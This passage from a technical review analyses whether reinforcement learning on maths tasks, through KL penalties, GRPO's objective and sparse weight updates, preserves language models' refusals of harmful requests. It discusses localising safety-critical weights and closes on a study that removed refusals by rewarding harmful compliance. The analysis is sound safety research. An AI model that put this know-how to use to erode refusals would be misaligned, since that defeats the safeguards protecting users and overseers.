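SFT and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also differ in which direction of KL divergence they minimise. SFT minimises the forward divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the target policy that supplies the examples. This divergence is large when the model gives little probability to outputs the target often produces. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is large when the model produces outputs the target rarely would. Here the target $\pi^*$ is the starting model reweighted toward high reward.

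Chen and colleagues used a simulation with bell curves to test the usual intuition that reinforcement learning should forget more. The intuition is that forward KL spreads a model over every peak of the target distribution, while reverse KL lets it settle on one peak and drop the rest. In the simulation, the ideal policy had an old peak for existing knowledge, with 75 percent of the probability, and a new peak for the new task, with 25 percent. They trained each policy until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, then measured how much overlap with the old peak it had lost.

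The intuition held for a policy that started with a single peak, where forward KL lost 0.64 of the overlap and reverse KL lost 0.70. The result changed when the policy started with two peaks, one near the old target and a smaller one some way from the new target. Forward KL lost 0.12, whereas reverse KL moved the smaller peak to the new target and left the old one largely intact. The team argues that language models resemble the two-peak policy because they can already do many different things. Even with two peaks, though, reverse KL began to cause forgetting when the team moved the new target further away.

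Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, explain the two-peaked case mathematically. Let $w$ be the probability that the model gives to the old peak. If the peaks don't overlap and the SFT data come only from the new one, the SFT loss contains the term

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-w}$$

which is smallest at $w=0$. SFT therefore drives out the old behaviour, however well the model represents it. With reverse KL, $w$ moves toward whatever share the old peak has in the target.

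Retention therefore depends on the target. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that reverse KL preserves the old peak when the target explicitly includes it. They also show that a reward-seeking objective from another method, TTT-Discover, can move all the probability to the higher-reward peak if the pull toward the starting model is too weak.

The simulations have no prompts, so they don't directly model how maths training affects refusals of harmful requests, which are responses to different prompts. The simulations fit better when the model sometimes refuses a training prompt and sometimes answers it. Refusals and answers then form two peaks in the distribution of responses to the same prompt, and the reward can favour one over the other.

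### From lost skills to lost refusals

The six older benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used for language models cover common sense, factual accuracy, general knowledge, instruction following and coding, but none measures refusals. Their results show that GRPO can preserve skills, but extending this to refusals is an inference.

Chen and colleagues included two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, because fine-tuning often erodes safety, but they report only the average loss over all held-out tasks. For their larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, that average ranged from −0.5 to 3.4 points after GRPO, against 5.6 to 38.5 after SFT. These results are encouraging for GRPO, but they don't establish that refusals survived, because the safety sets are two of the five tasks in each average. An average loss of 3.4 points means 17 points in total, all of which could in principle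 have come from the safety sets. An average near zero could also hide a fall in safety that was offset by gains on other tasks.

Refusals may also be easier to lose than skills. A model that forgets how to write code has lost an ability, whereas a model that stops refusing may simply give an answer it could already have written. Take a harmful prompt whose refusal probability falls from 0.95 to 0.70. The smallest drift on that prompt that permits the change is

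$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.70}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.30}\approx 0.20\text{ nats}$$

or about an eighth of the distance to the nearest successful policy in the maths example.

Low drift on maths problems doesn't rule out a change of that size on harmful prompts. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that, applied to refusals, limits the change in the refusal rate on a set of prompts to at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the average drift over whole responses to those prompts. The bound guarantees a change of at most 10 percentage points only if drift on the harmful prompts is at most 0.02 nats. Luo and colleagues argue that drift on the new task can substitute for drift on the old prompts only when the two sets of prompts are sufficiently similar, and a geometry problem has little in common with a request for a weapon.

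Their experiments also cast doubt on how well reinforcement learning preserves skills. They trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent reasoning tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that standard reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting of earlier tasks. They suggest that previous studies found less forgetting partly because those studies used a narrow range of tasks or older datasets that may have been in the models' pretraining data.

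There is some evidence that the same amount of drift can damage safety to different degrees. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tracked a safety reward as Mistral and Qwen models drifted during fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. How much of the reward survived depended on a setting in the earlier safety training. If that holds for outcome-rewarded training too, predicting how many refusals a model would lose would require knowing how firmly it had learned them, as well as how far it had drifted.

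### When a refusal scores zero

Staying close to the starting model does not protect a refusal that scores zero on a training prompt. Of the policies that always succeed on that prompt, the one closest to the starting model keeps that model's successful responses in their original relative proportions and removes all other responses, including the refusal.

Suppose a model refuses a training prompt in 90 percent of samples and answers correctly in the other 10 percent. The nearest policy that always succeeds never refuses, and its distance from the original model is $-\ln(0.10)$, or about 2.3 nats. If the model originally refused only 30 percent of the time, the distance is 0.36 nats. Staying close to the original model affects which correct answers the trained model gives, but not whether it keeps refusing. How quickly the refusals disappear depends on the advantages. If the model refuses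 in every rollout, there is no successful answer to reinforce.

A developer looking at average drift could easily miss this. If 1 percent of the training prompts were like the one with the 90 percent refusal rate, removing every refusal to them would add only 0.023 nats to the average drift over the training set.

Once a model has lost refusals, on-policy training may also have difficulty restoring them. *ThinkSafe* notes that sampling from a reasoning model can yield few acceptable refusals to harmful requests, so a reward for refusing has little to reinforce. The losses may also spread beyond the training prompts. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmless prompts to make refusals more likely, then fine-tuned models to answer them. They found that the models then complied with harmful requests more often.

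## The KL penalty that ties the model to its starting point

A model trained on its own samples tends to stay near its starting point even when nothing in the objective requires it. The KL penalty makes staying close an explicit part of the objective. Cho and colleagues base their theory of why RLVR preserves safety on this penalty. Whether the penalty can protect refusals depends on its weight, $\beta$, and on the prompts used to compute it.

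### The optimum of the penalised objective

Take a single training prompt and suppose that training can reach any distribution $\pi$ over responses. The objective is

$$F(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$F(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

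The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad F(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term of $F$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is usually called an exponential tilt.

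Suppose the reference model refuses a training prompt 30% of the time and its other answers are correct 60% of the time. Its responses are then 42% correct answers, 28% wrong answers and 30% refusals. If only correct answers earn a reward of 1, the refusal rate at the optimum is

$$\frac{0.30}{0.42\,e^{1/\beta}+0.58}$$

At $\beta=1$ the refusal rate is about 17%. At $\beta=0.1$ the multiplier for correct answers is about 22,000, and the refusal rate falls to 0.003%. Limiting the fall to five percentage points would require a $\beta$ of about 2.6. The ratio of refusals to wrong answers stays at 30 to 28 for every value of $\beta$, because both score zero. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the nearest policy that always succeeds, which never refuses this prompt.

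Developers use values of $\beta$ much smaller than 2.6. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Chen and colleagues used 0.05. Cho and colleagues list 0.0001 at 7B and 0.001 at 32B for the models they trained themselves. With $\beta=0.001$, the multiplier is $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits. At that optimum, refusals would almost disappear on every training prompt that the starting model could sometimes answer correctly.

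However, the trained models were far from that optimum. At $\beta=0.0001$, a model at the optimum would solve nearly every training problem that the starting model had a realistic chance of solving. Yet the 7B instruction-tuned model did slightly worse on MATH500 after training than before. Training evidently stopped long before the penalty and the reward balanced, so the formula for the optimum poorly describes the models whose safety the team measured.

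### How GRPO changes the calculation

The derivation uses the raw reward and the exact KL divergence, but GRPO changes both. It divides the reward by its standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when a fraction $p$ of rollouts succeed. The standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the reward gap between a correct answer and a refusal, which makes the penalty weaker relative to the reward.

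*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses training that solves this problem in rounds. The optimum of each round is still a tilt of the reference model, but the exponent is roughly $1/\big(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)$ instead of $1/\beta$, where $p$ is the success rate from the previous round. As the model improves, the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ shrinks and the penalty weakens further. In the example with $\beta=1$, the refusal rate falls from 30 percent to 8.0, 4.1, 1.7 and 0.3 percent over four rounds, and then to almost zero. With the raw reward, it would have settled at 17 percent.

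GRPO also estimates the KL divergence in an unusual way. For each sampled response, it computes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-1$$

When the samples come from the current model, the average of this quantity is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as intended. But training follows the gradient, and the software differentiates the expression without allowing for the effect of the weights on which responses it samples. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the resulting gradient belongs to the opposite divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. For large groups and two possible outcomes, they find that training settles at a success rate of

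$$P=\frac{1+2\beta^2p_{\text{ref}}+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2p_{\text{ref}}(1-p_{\text{ref}})}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate. Refusals and wrong answers again keep their original ratio, so the formula also gives a refusal rate for the example.

| $\beta$ | Refusal rate with raw reward and exact KL | Refusal rate with GRPO as coded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 9.8% |
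| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.17% |
| 0.04 | 0.000000001% | 0.028% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.00002% |

GRPO's version of the penalty leaves more refusals at small $\beta$ because the refusal rate falls with $\beta^2$ rather than exponentially. With groups of only two rollouts, 1.2 percent would remain at $\beta=0.04$. That was the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper, and they suggest that the outcome at this setting may mostly reflect the reward.

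A single update shows why the penalty is so weak. Ignoring clipping, GRPO weights each token's gradient by

$$A+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1\right)$$

Suppose training has already cut the refusal probability from 0.30 to 0.03, and that all refusals open with the same token. The ratio of the starting probability to the current probability at that token is 10, so the penalty contributes $9\beta$. If one rollout in a group of eight refuses and the other seven are correct, the refusal has an advantage of −2.65. The penalty offsets 0.36 of this at $\beta=0.04$ and only 0.009 at $\beta=0.001$.

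PPO usually includes the penalty in the reward, and its gradient then corresponds to the intended divergence. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO can get the same result by multiplying each penalty term by the ratio of the response's current probability to its old one. A paper that reports only a value for $\beta$ therefore omits how the penalty was applied, which affects the gradient. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) is clearer than most because it lists separate settings for a penalty in the reward and a penalty in the loss, both switched off.

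### The safety theorem of Cho and colleagues

The theorem treats a response as following one of a finite number of "token paths". Cho and colleagues assume that each path $r$ has a fixed probability of success, $g(r)$, and a fixed probability of being safe, $s(r)$. At the optimum, the tilt multiplies the probability of each path by a weight $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$ before rescaling. The proof then gives the change in expected safety on a prompt:

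$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

The covariance is positive if safe paths tend to be the successful ones and negative if unsafe paths succeed more often. If safety and success are statistically independent, it is zero, and training leaves safety unchanged whatever the value of $\beta$. Without independence, the team proves that the change is at most

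$$\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\right)^2\right]$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, like KL, measures how far apart two distributions are.

The assumption that each path has a fixed success rate rests on earlier findings that reasoning patterns stay fairly consistent during training. This is a problem if a path means something broad, such as a method that works 60 percent of the time, because the reward would also favour successful uses of that method and raise its success rate. But the theorem still holds if a path is defined as a complete response, which either succeeds or doesn't, so this assumption isn't the weakest part of the argument.

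Independence between safety and success is much harder to defend. If refusing is the safe response in the earlier example and every answer is unsafe, safety and success are negatively related, because a refusal always scores zero. The covariance formula gives a change of −0.126 at $\beta=1$, the same fall from 30 to 17 percent as before.

The chi-squared bound doesn't help much here. It allows safety, which ranges from 0 to 1, to change by up to 0.49 at $\beta=1$ and 1.18 at $\beta=0.1$. When $\beta$ is small, the bound approaches $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the starting success rate, so it rules nothing out unless $p$ is above 0.5. Even at $p=0.9$, it allows a change of 0.33. A slightly sharper version of the same proof would halve all these figures, but they would still be too large to be reassuring.

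On an ordinary maths problem, independence holds trivially because practically every response is safe, which leaves almost no variation in safety to covary with anything else. The theorem's prediction that the model's answers to maths problems will remain safe is correct but unsurprising.

Cho and colleagues attribute the similar harmfulness scores of GRPO and REINFORCE++ to a shared exponential-tilt optimum. But Vojnovic and Yun's analysis gives GRPO a different optimum, and the harmful rate fell more than twice as far with REINFORCE++ as with GRPO. Cho and colleagues also didn't run an ablation on $\beta$. Their 32B run used ten times the $\beta$ of their 7B runs, yet its harmful rate rose more than that of the 7B instruction-tuned model. The difference in model size prevents a fair comparison, but nothing in these results suggests that a larger $\beta$ helped.

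### Harmful prompts outside the training set

The theorem's most serious limitation is that the objective averages both the reward and the penalty over training prompts. Cho and colleagues suggest that independence holds when the reward is zero outside the target task. That would be right if the training set included harmful prompts on which every response scored zero, because every weight $w$ would then be the same, and the optimum on those prompts would be exactly the reference model for any positive $\beta$.

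A maths training set contains no harmful requests. Two models could therefore give identical answers to every training problem even if one refuses all harmful requests and the other refuses none. They would have the same reward and the same KL penalty, so they would score equally on the objective. The proof that the optimum is unique applies only to prompts in the training set.

Shared weights might still carry some of the protection across. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the drift on a set of prompts is approximately

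$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's outputs on those prompts are to each change in the weights. The penalty limits this quantity for the matrix computed on training prompts, whereas the safety of refusals depends on the matrix for harmful prompts. Low drift on maths guarantees low drift on harmful prompts only if every weight change that strongly affects the second also has a reasonably strong effect on the first. The team doesn't test whether this is true.

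Training is unlikely to make a weight change that has no effect on the maths answers, because the reward has no gradient in that direction, even though the penalty doesn't prevent it. A change is more dangerous if it improves the maths answers while altering them only slightly, but has a large effect on replies to harmful requests. The reward reinforces such a change, and the penalty on maths prompts does little to prevent it.

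Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove lower bounds on the reward that a trained model will earn on new prompts, but only when those prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. For any other distribution, their method needs a labelled sample from it that the developer did not use to choose the model. A guarantee about refusals therefore has to come from testing refusals. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and with 1,000 harmful prompts, a standard inequality gives a margin of about four percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

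### Training without a penalty or with a moving reference

*DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used variant of GRPO, is one of the recipes that dropped the KL penalty. It argues that preference training aims to adjust a model without moving it far, but a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can diverge substantially from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary there. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective by default. Neither paper gives safety as a reason for or against dropping the penalty.

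Several comparisons suggest that dropping the penalty does little harm to accuracy. *iGRPO* (2026) tried several small values of $\beta$ and found gains so small that it recommends zero for simplicity. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty from GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B raised average accuracy from 53.4 to 54.0 percent.

The penalty can also hinder training. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, tried $\beta=0.001$ to stop the model from producing nonsensical and repetitive text. The reward levelled off, and the developers got better results from limiting the size of each gradient update. So even a small $\beta$ can noticeably affect a finite training run, although it barely changes the theoretical optimum.

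*Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the KL penalty because its starting model could already reason coherently, and found that the penalty made training more stable and preserved variety in the outputs. As training went on, though, the KL term began to dominate the loss and the updates shrank, so the developers periodically reset the reference model, as R1-Zero's developers did.

Resetting the reference model can increase the loss of refusals. If each period of training reached its optimum before the reset, the tilts would multiply, and $k$ periods at a given $\beta$ would have the same effect as one period at $\beta/k$. In the worked example, ten periods at $\beta=1$ would cut the refusal rate to 0.003 percent, the same as a single period at 0.1. Real periods stop short of the optimum, so the actual loss should be smaller. But any refusals lost before a reset are missing from the new reference model,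 and the penalty then makes them harder to regain.

### Comparisons with the penalty on and off

In the most relevant ablation, Chen and colleagues found that removing GRPO's KL penalty usually didn't increase forgetting. They compared $\beta=0.05$ with $\beta=0$, and only the Llama models trained on instruction following forgot more without the penalty. They updated the weights immediately after sampling each group, so clipping never took effect and the runs at $\beta=0$ had no explicit restraint on drift. As in their other experiments, the averaged losses could hide a change in refusals.

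*APO* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found by contrast that keeping the penalty helped. The model trained without it did better on a visual maths benchmark at most steps but later declined. The model trained with it kept improving on that benchmark and was ahead on general benchmarks throughout. The paper attributes the decline to forgetting as the model moved away from its reference.

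*Where to Look* (2026) trains models to move through a scene to a target viewpoint. GRPO made the starting model worse at this task, but a stronger penalty reduced the decline. The success rate fell from 24.8 percent to 15.0 percent at $\beta=0.05$ and to 9.4 percent at $\beta=0.01$, and decisions about when to stop also got worse as $\beta$ fell. This is evidence that the penalty can preserve behaviour on the training task, which is where it should work in theory.

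None of these comparisons includes separate refusal results with the penalty on and off, so they don't directly measure how much the penalty protects refusals. It isn't always necessary, since three of the four Olmo 3 models became safer without one. The penalty also seems unlikely to have contributed much to Cho and colleagues' results at the values of $\beta$ they used.

### A penalty computed on harmful prompts

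The obvious remedy is to compute a penalty where the refusals are. A developer could collect a set $H$ of harmful prompts, give them no reward, and subtract a second term from the objective:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

Computing the divergence in this direction requires only responses from the reference model, which the developer can sample once before training. Training the model to imitate those saved responses would risk the forgetting that Chen's team saw when models trained on a fixed set of their own old samples. Matching the reference model's full probability distribution over each next token should be safer, because the gradient is zero once the two models agree.

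The weight $\lambda$ would have to be much larger than the usual $\beta$. A fall in refusal probability from 0.95 to 0.70 is a drift of at least 0.20 nats. At $\lambda=0.001$ the penalty for this drift is 0.0002, which one extra correct answer in every 5,000 training rollouts would offset. At $\lambda=0.1$ it would take one in 50. The penalty and the reward compete only where the same model parameters affect both kinds of prompt, so a large $\lambda$ need not reduce accuracy much, but the size of the effect would have to be measured.

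Such a penalty would preserve the starting model's faults on those prompts along with its refusals. If the model gives harmful help to one request in ten, the penalty would hold it to that rate. A penalty applied only to plainly worded requests may also do little to preserve refusals when requests are disguised as fiction or spread over several turns. Still, measuring the drift on harmful prompts would be worthwhile even without penalising it, because the bound of Luo and colleagues uses that drift to limit how much the refusal rate can change.

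## Small and sparse weight changes

If reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, it might not change the ones that produce refusals. Refusals could then survive even when the objective includes nothing to protect them, such as a KL penalty that restrains the model's outputs.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten public models with the models they started from and counted the weights whose stored values had stayed the same. This share is the update sparsity:

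$$\text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. Sparsity ranged from 68.5 to 96.0 percent, so training changed roughly 5 to 30 percent of the weights. In R1-Zero, 86 percent of the weights remained unchanged through thousands of training steps. SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The team suggests that reinforcement learning may preserve earlier capabilities better than SFT because it updates far fewer weights. If this also holds for refusals, it would help explain why Cho and colleagues found that harmfulness rose much less after RLVR than after SFT.

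The paper counts preference methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning. Six of the ten models were trained with such methods, including the three with the highest sparsity. The four trained on their own rollouts had sparsity between 68.5 and 86.0 percent.

### Where the changes fall

The sparse changes were spread across the model. Nearly every weight matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed entries, and only the small normalisation layers stayed almost fixed. The change to a typical matrix also had more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank, so it could alter the layer's output in almost every independent direction.

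The rank result is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how small a component must be before it counts as zero. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) measured the changes that SFT made to Qwen2.5-0.5B. With a cutoff at 1 percent of the largest component, the rank of the changes was 0.973 of the maximum, compared with 0.996 for pure noise. At a 10 percent cutoff, the figures were 0.787 and 0.964. Near-full rank may therefore mostly reflect many tiny components.

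The changed weights seem to account for nearly everything the model learned. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. One run used DPO and the other used PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also scores intermediate steps. In the repeated runs, 94.0 percent of weights for DPO and 90.5 percent for PRIME were identical to the original run's final weights, and every weight matched to within 0.0001. The restricted PRIME model did slightly better on MATH500 than the original, scoring 72.2 percent against 69.8.

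Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a KL penalty left 69.8 percent of its weights unchanged, compared with 68.8 percent without the penalty, so the penalty hardly mattered. The source of the training text mattered much more. SFT on a model's own correct samples left 91.2 percent of weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left 7.7 percent. On this evidence, sparsity comes from training on text that the model already finds likely, and SFT can produce it too. But some of these comparisons use public models whose other training settings also differed.

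### Away from the principal weights

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for SFT. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. Mukherjee's team had used a looser test that ignored any difference below 0.00001, so a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would have counted as unchanged.

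Measured sparsity depends heavily on the choice of test. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the looser test to two of the models Zhu's team had studied. They measured 70.3 percent sparsity for DeepCoder-1.5B and 77.4 percent for DeepScaleR-1.5B. Zhu's team had found 45.5 and 53.8 percent with the stricter test, and by that count reinforcement learning changed about half the weights of these models. Wu's team also found 60.4 percent sparsity in an SFT model and 46.5 percent in a reinforcement learning model, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce sparser changes than SFT.

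Zhu and colleagues focused on which weights change. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into simple pieces, ordered by how strongly each one amplifies its input. The strongest pieces define the principal directions. The principal weights are those at the positions of the largest entries in a matrix rebuilt from these pieces alone. Reinforcement learning changed the principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. It also left the principal directions almost unchanged, while SFT rotated them noticeably.

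Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates. The first is that each on-policy step moves the output distribution only slightly, even without a KL penalty. If the drift in one step is at most $K$, the size of the weight change $\Delta$ is limited to approximately

$$\|\Delta\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs along the directions in which the weights move. The second gate is the shape of the pretrained model. Its outputs are very sensitive to some weight changes and barely react to others, and a step with little drift tends to go where the outputs barely react. The third is numerical rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

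The team tested the second gate by rotating the internal coordinates of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning runs tend to change the same weights. After the rotation, the overlap between the weights changed in the new run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in the two rotated layers but stayed high in the others. This is good evidence that the starting weights determine which weights training changes.

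It is less clear that this protects refusals. The bound on the weight change is loosest where $\mu$ is small, which is where updates should go according to the theory. The team also couldn't measure sensitivity directly in models that write long chains of reasoning, so it used the principal weights as a stand-in. Support for this choice comes from earlier experiments in which disturbing those weights sharply damaged reasoning, but a weight that hardly affects reasoning could still affect refusals.

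### Why most stored weights do not move

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding when weights are stored. Most language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight $w$ moves to the next value only if a change carries it past the midpoint, which is roughly $|w|/256$ away.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, compare this threshold with the size of a training step. The usual optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so its steps are about as large as the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. A typical learning rate for reinforcement learning is 0.000003. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004, or 13 times as large as one step.

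A single step can change a stored weight only if the weight is smaller than about 256 times the learning rate, or roughly 0.0008. In the five models Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95 to 98 percent of weights were larger than that. They found that about 99 percent of stored weights stayed the same from one step to the next, although about 99 percent had a non-zero gradient.

The small steps are not necessarily lost, because training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in float32, a more precise format, and adds every step to it. About 13 steps in the same direction would move the example weight to its next bfloat16 value, whereas steps in alternating directions would cancel out. Training may therefore have pushed a weight that appears unchanged, but not far enough or consistently enough to reach the next value. Mukherjee's team, which described most weights in the PRIME run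 as untouched, had supposed that training ignored them.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the effect of the format directly by counting the weights that changed at each update in one GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Number format | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46% |
| float16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

The training was the same in every row. Even in bfloat16, 94 to 95 percent of the model's weight matrices and vectors had at least one changed entry.

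Learning rate may also explain part of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning usually needs lower rates than SFT, and in their runs, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld's team, who found that float32 storage removed most of the sparsity without improving task performance. If sparsity itself protects refusals, a model trained and stored in float32 should lose more refusals than one trained and stored in bfloat16, which would be fairly easy to check.

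Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't explain why some weights stay unchanged. The float32 copy accumulates every step, so consistent updates to a weight would eventually change its rounded value. The unchanged weights must therefore be receiving weak or inconsistent updates, and the rotation experiment suggests that the pretrained model determines which weights these are.

Sparsity also falls as training goes on. Wu and colleagues found that the share of unchanged weights gradually declined during PPO training in two models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, while accuracy went up and down. Mukherjee's team saw a similar decline in PRIME, levelling off at around 80 percent. Zhu's team, using a stricter measure, found sparsity of 38.4 and 36.3 percent in two models with especially long training, compared with 45.5 to 53.8 percent in three others from the same starting model. Any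 protection that depends on sparsity should therefore weaken in long runs.

### Where refusals sit in the network

Sparse weight changes would preserve refusals if they left the weights that produce refusals unchanged. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for those weights by copying parts of a safety-trained model into a model of the same design that lacked the safety training. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, and chose harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. They tested the resulting hybrid models on sets of up to 30 prompts, and each hybrid's score shows how much of the refusal behaviour was transferred with the copied weights.

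The team compared attention weights, which move information between tokens, with MLP weights, which process each token separately. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 on the prompt sets TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order.

| Weights copied | Qwen pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |

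MLP weights carried over far more refusals in every comparison. The team then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, but in five of them, adding another safety-trained block at some point reduced the number of refusals. In the Qwen pair, copying all the MLP weights also caused over-refusal on 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

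These samples are small, and a model may also refuse using weights other than those that can carry refusals into another model. Still, other methods also suggest that the mechanism is fairly compact. Zong and colleagues cite pruning experiments by Wei and colleagues (2024), who estimated that safety-critical regions make up about 3 percent of parameters. They also cite work on activations, the internal signals a model computes while reading a prompt. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in these signals strongly controls refusal, while Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several such directions.

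### Whether sparse changes miss them

Sparse training can still reach a compact safety mechanism because it changes a great many weights. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a safety-critical set of 3 percent contains 210 million weights. A run with 70 percent sparsity changes 2.1 billion weights, ten times as many. If those changes fell at random, they would hit about 63 million safety-critical weights. A run with 95 percent sparsity changes 350 million weights, which is still more than the number in the safety-critical set.

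Reinforcement learning's weight updates don't fall at random, so their overlap with the weights that refusals depend on could be higher or lower than chance. Training should tend to leave those weights unchanged if they are mainly principal weights, but change them more often than chance if they are small in magnitude. Wu and colleagues found most updates in the intermediate layers, where Zong's team also found the most effective block, but those layers make up most of the network, so the match could easily be chance.

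Zhu's team compared the weights changed by reinforcement learning with principal weights, and Zong's team located weights that transfer refusals, but neither compared the changed weights with those that transfer refusals. Counting the overlap would be a useful start. A more informative test would be to restore the middle MLP layers of a model that lost refusals during reinforcement learning to their values from before that training, and check whether the refusals return.

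Small weight changes can also add up. A unit with 4,000 inputs of size 1 and weights of size 0.01 with random signs has a typical output of about $0.01\sqrt{4000}$, or 0.63. If training shifts a fifth of the weights by 0.00004 each, always in the direction that raises the output, the weight vector moves by less than 0.2 percent of its length, but the output rises by 0.032, or about 5 percent of its typical size. Reinforcement learning pushes weights in coordinated directions like this because it follows a gradient.

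Models can also learn a lot through sparse updates. R1-Zero learned to reason at length while 86 percent of its weights stayed the same. Preference training, one of the stages that normally teach a model to refuse, left 81.4 percent of weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 95.2 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model. If updates this sparse can help teach refusals, they can presumably remove them too.

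### Losing refusals while still recognising harm

In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) show that reinforcement learning can remove refusals. They made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests in three ways: reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, SFT on harmful answers, and direct suppression of an internal feature linked to refusal. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, all the resulting models scored close to 5, while the original Qwen model scored 1.04 on one prompt set and 1.60 on the other.

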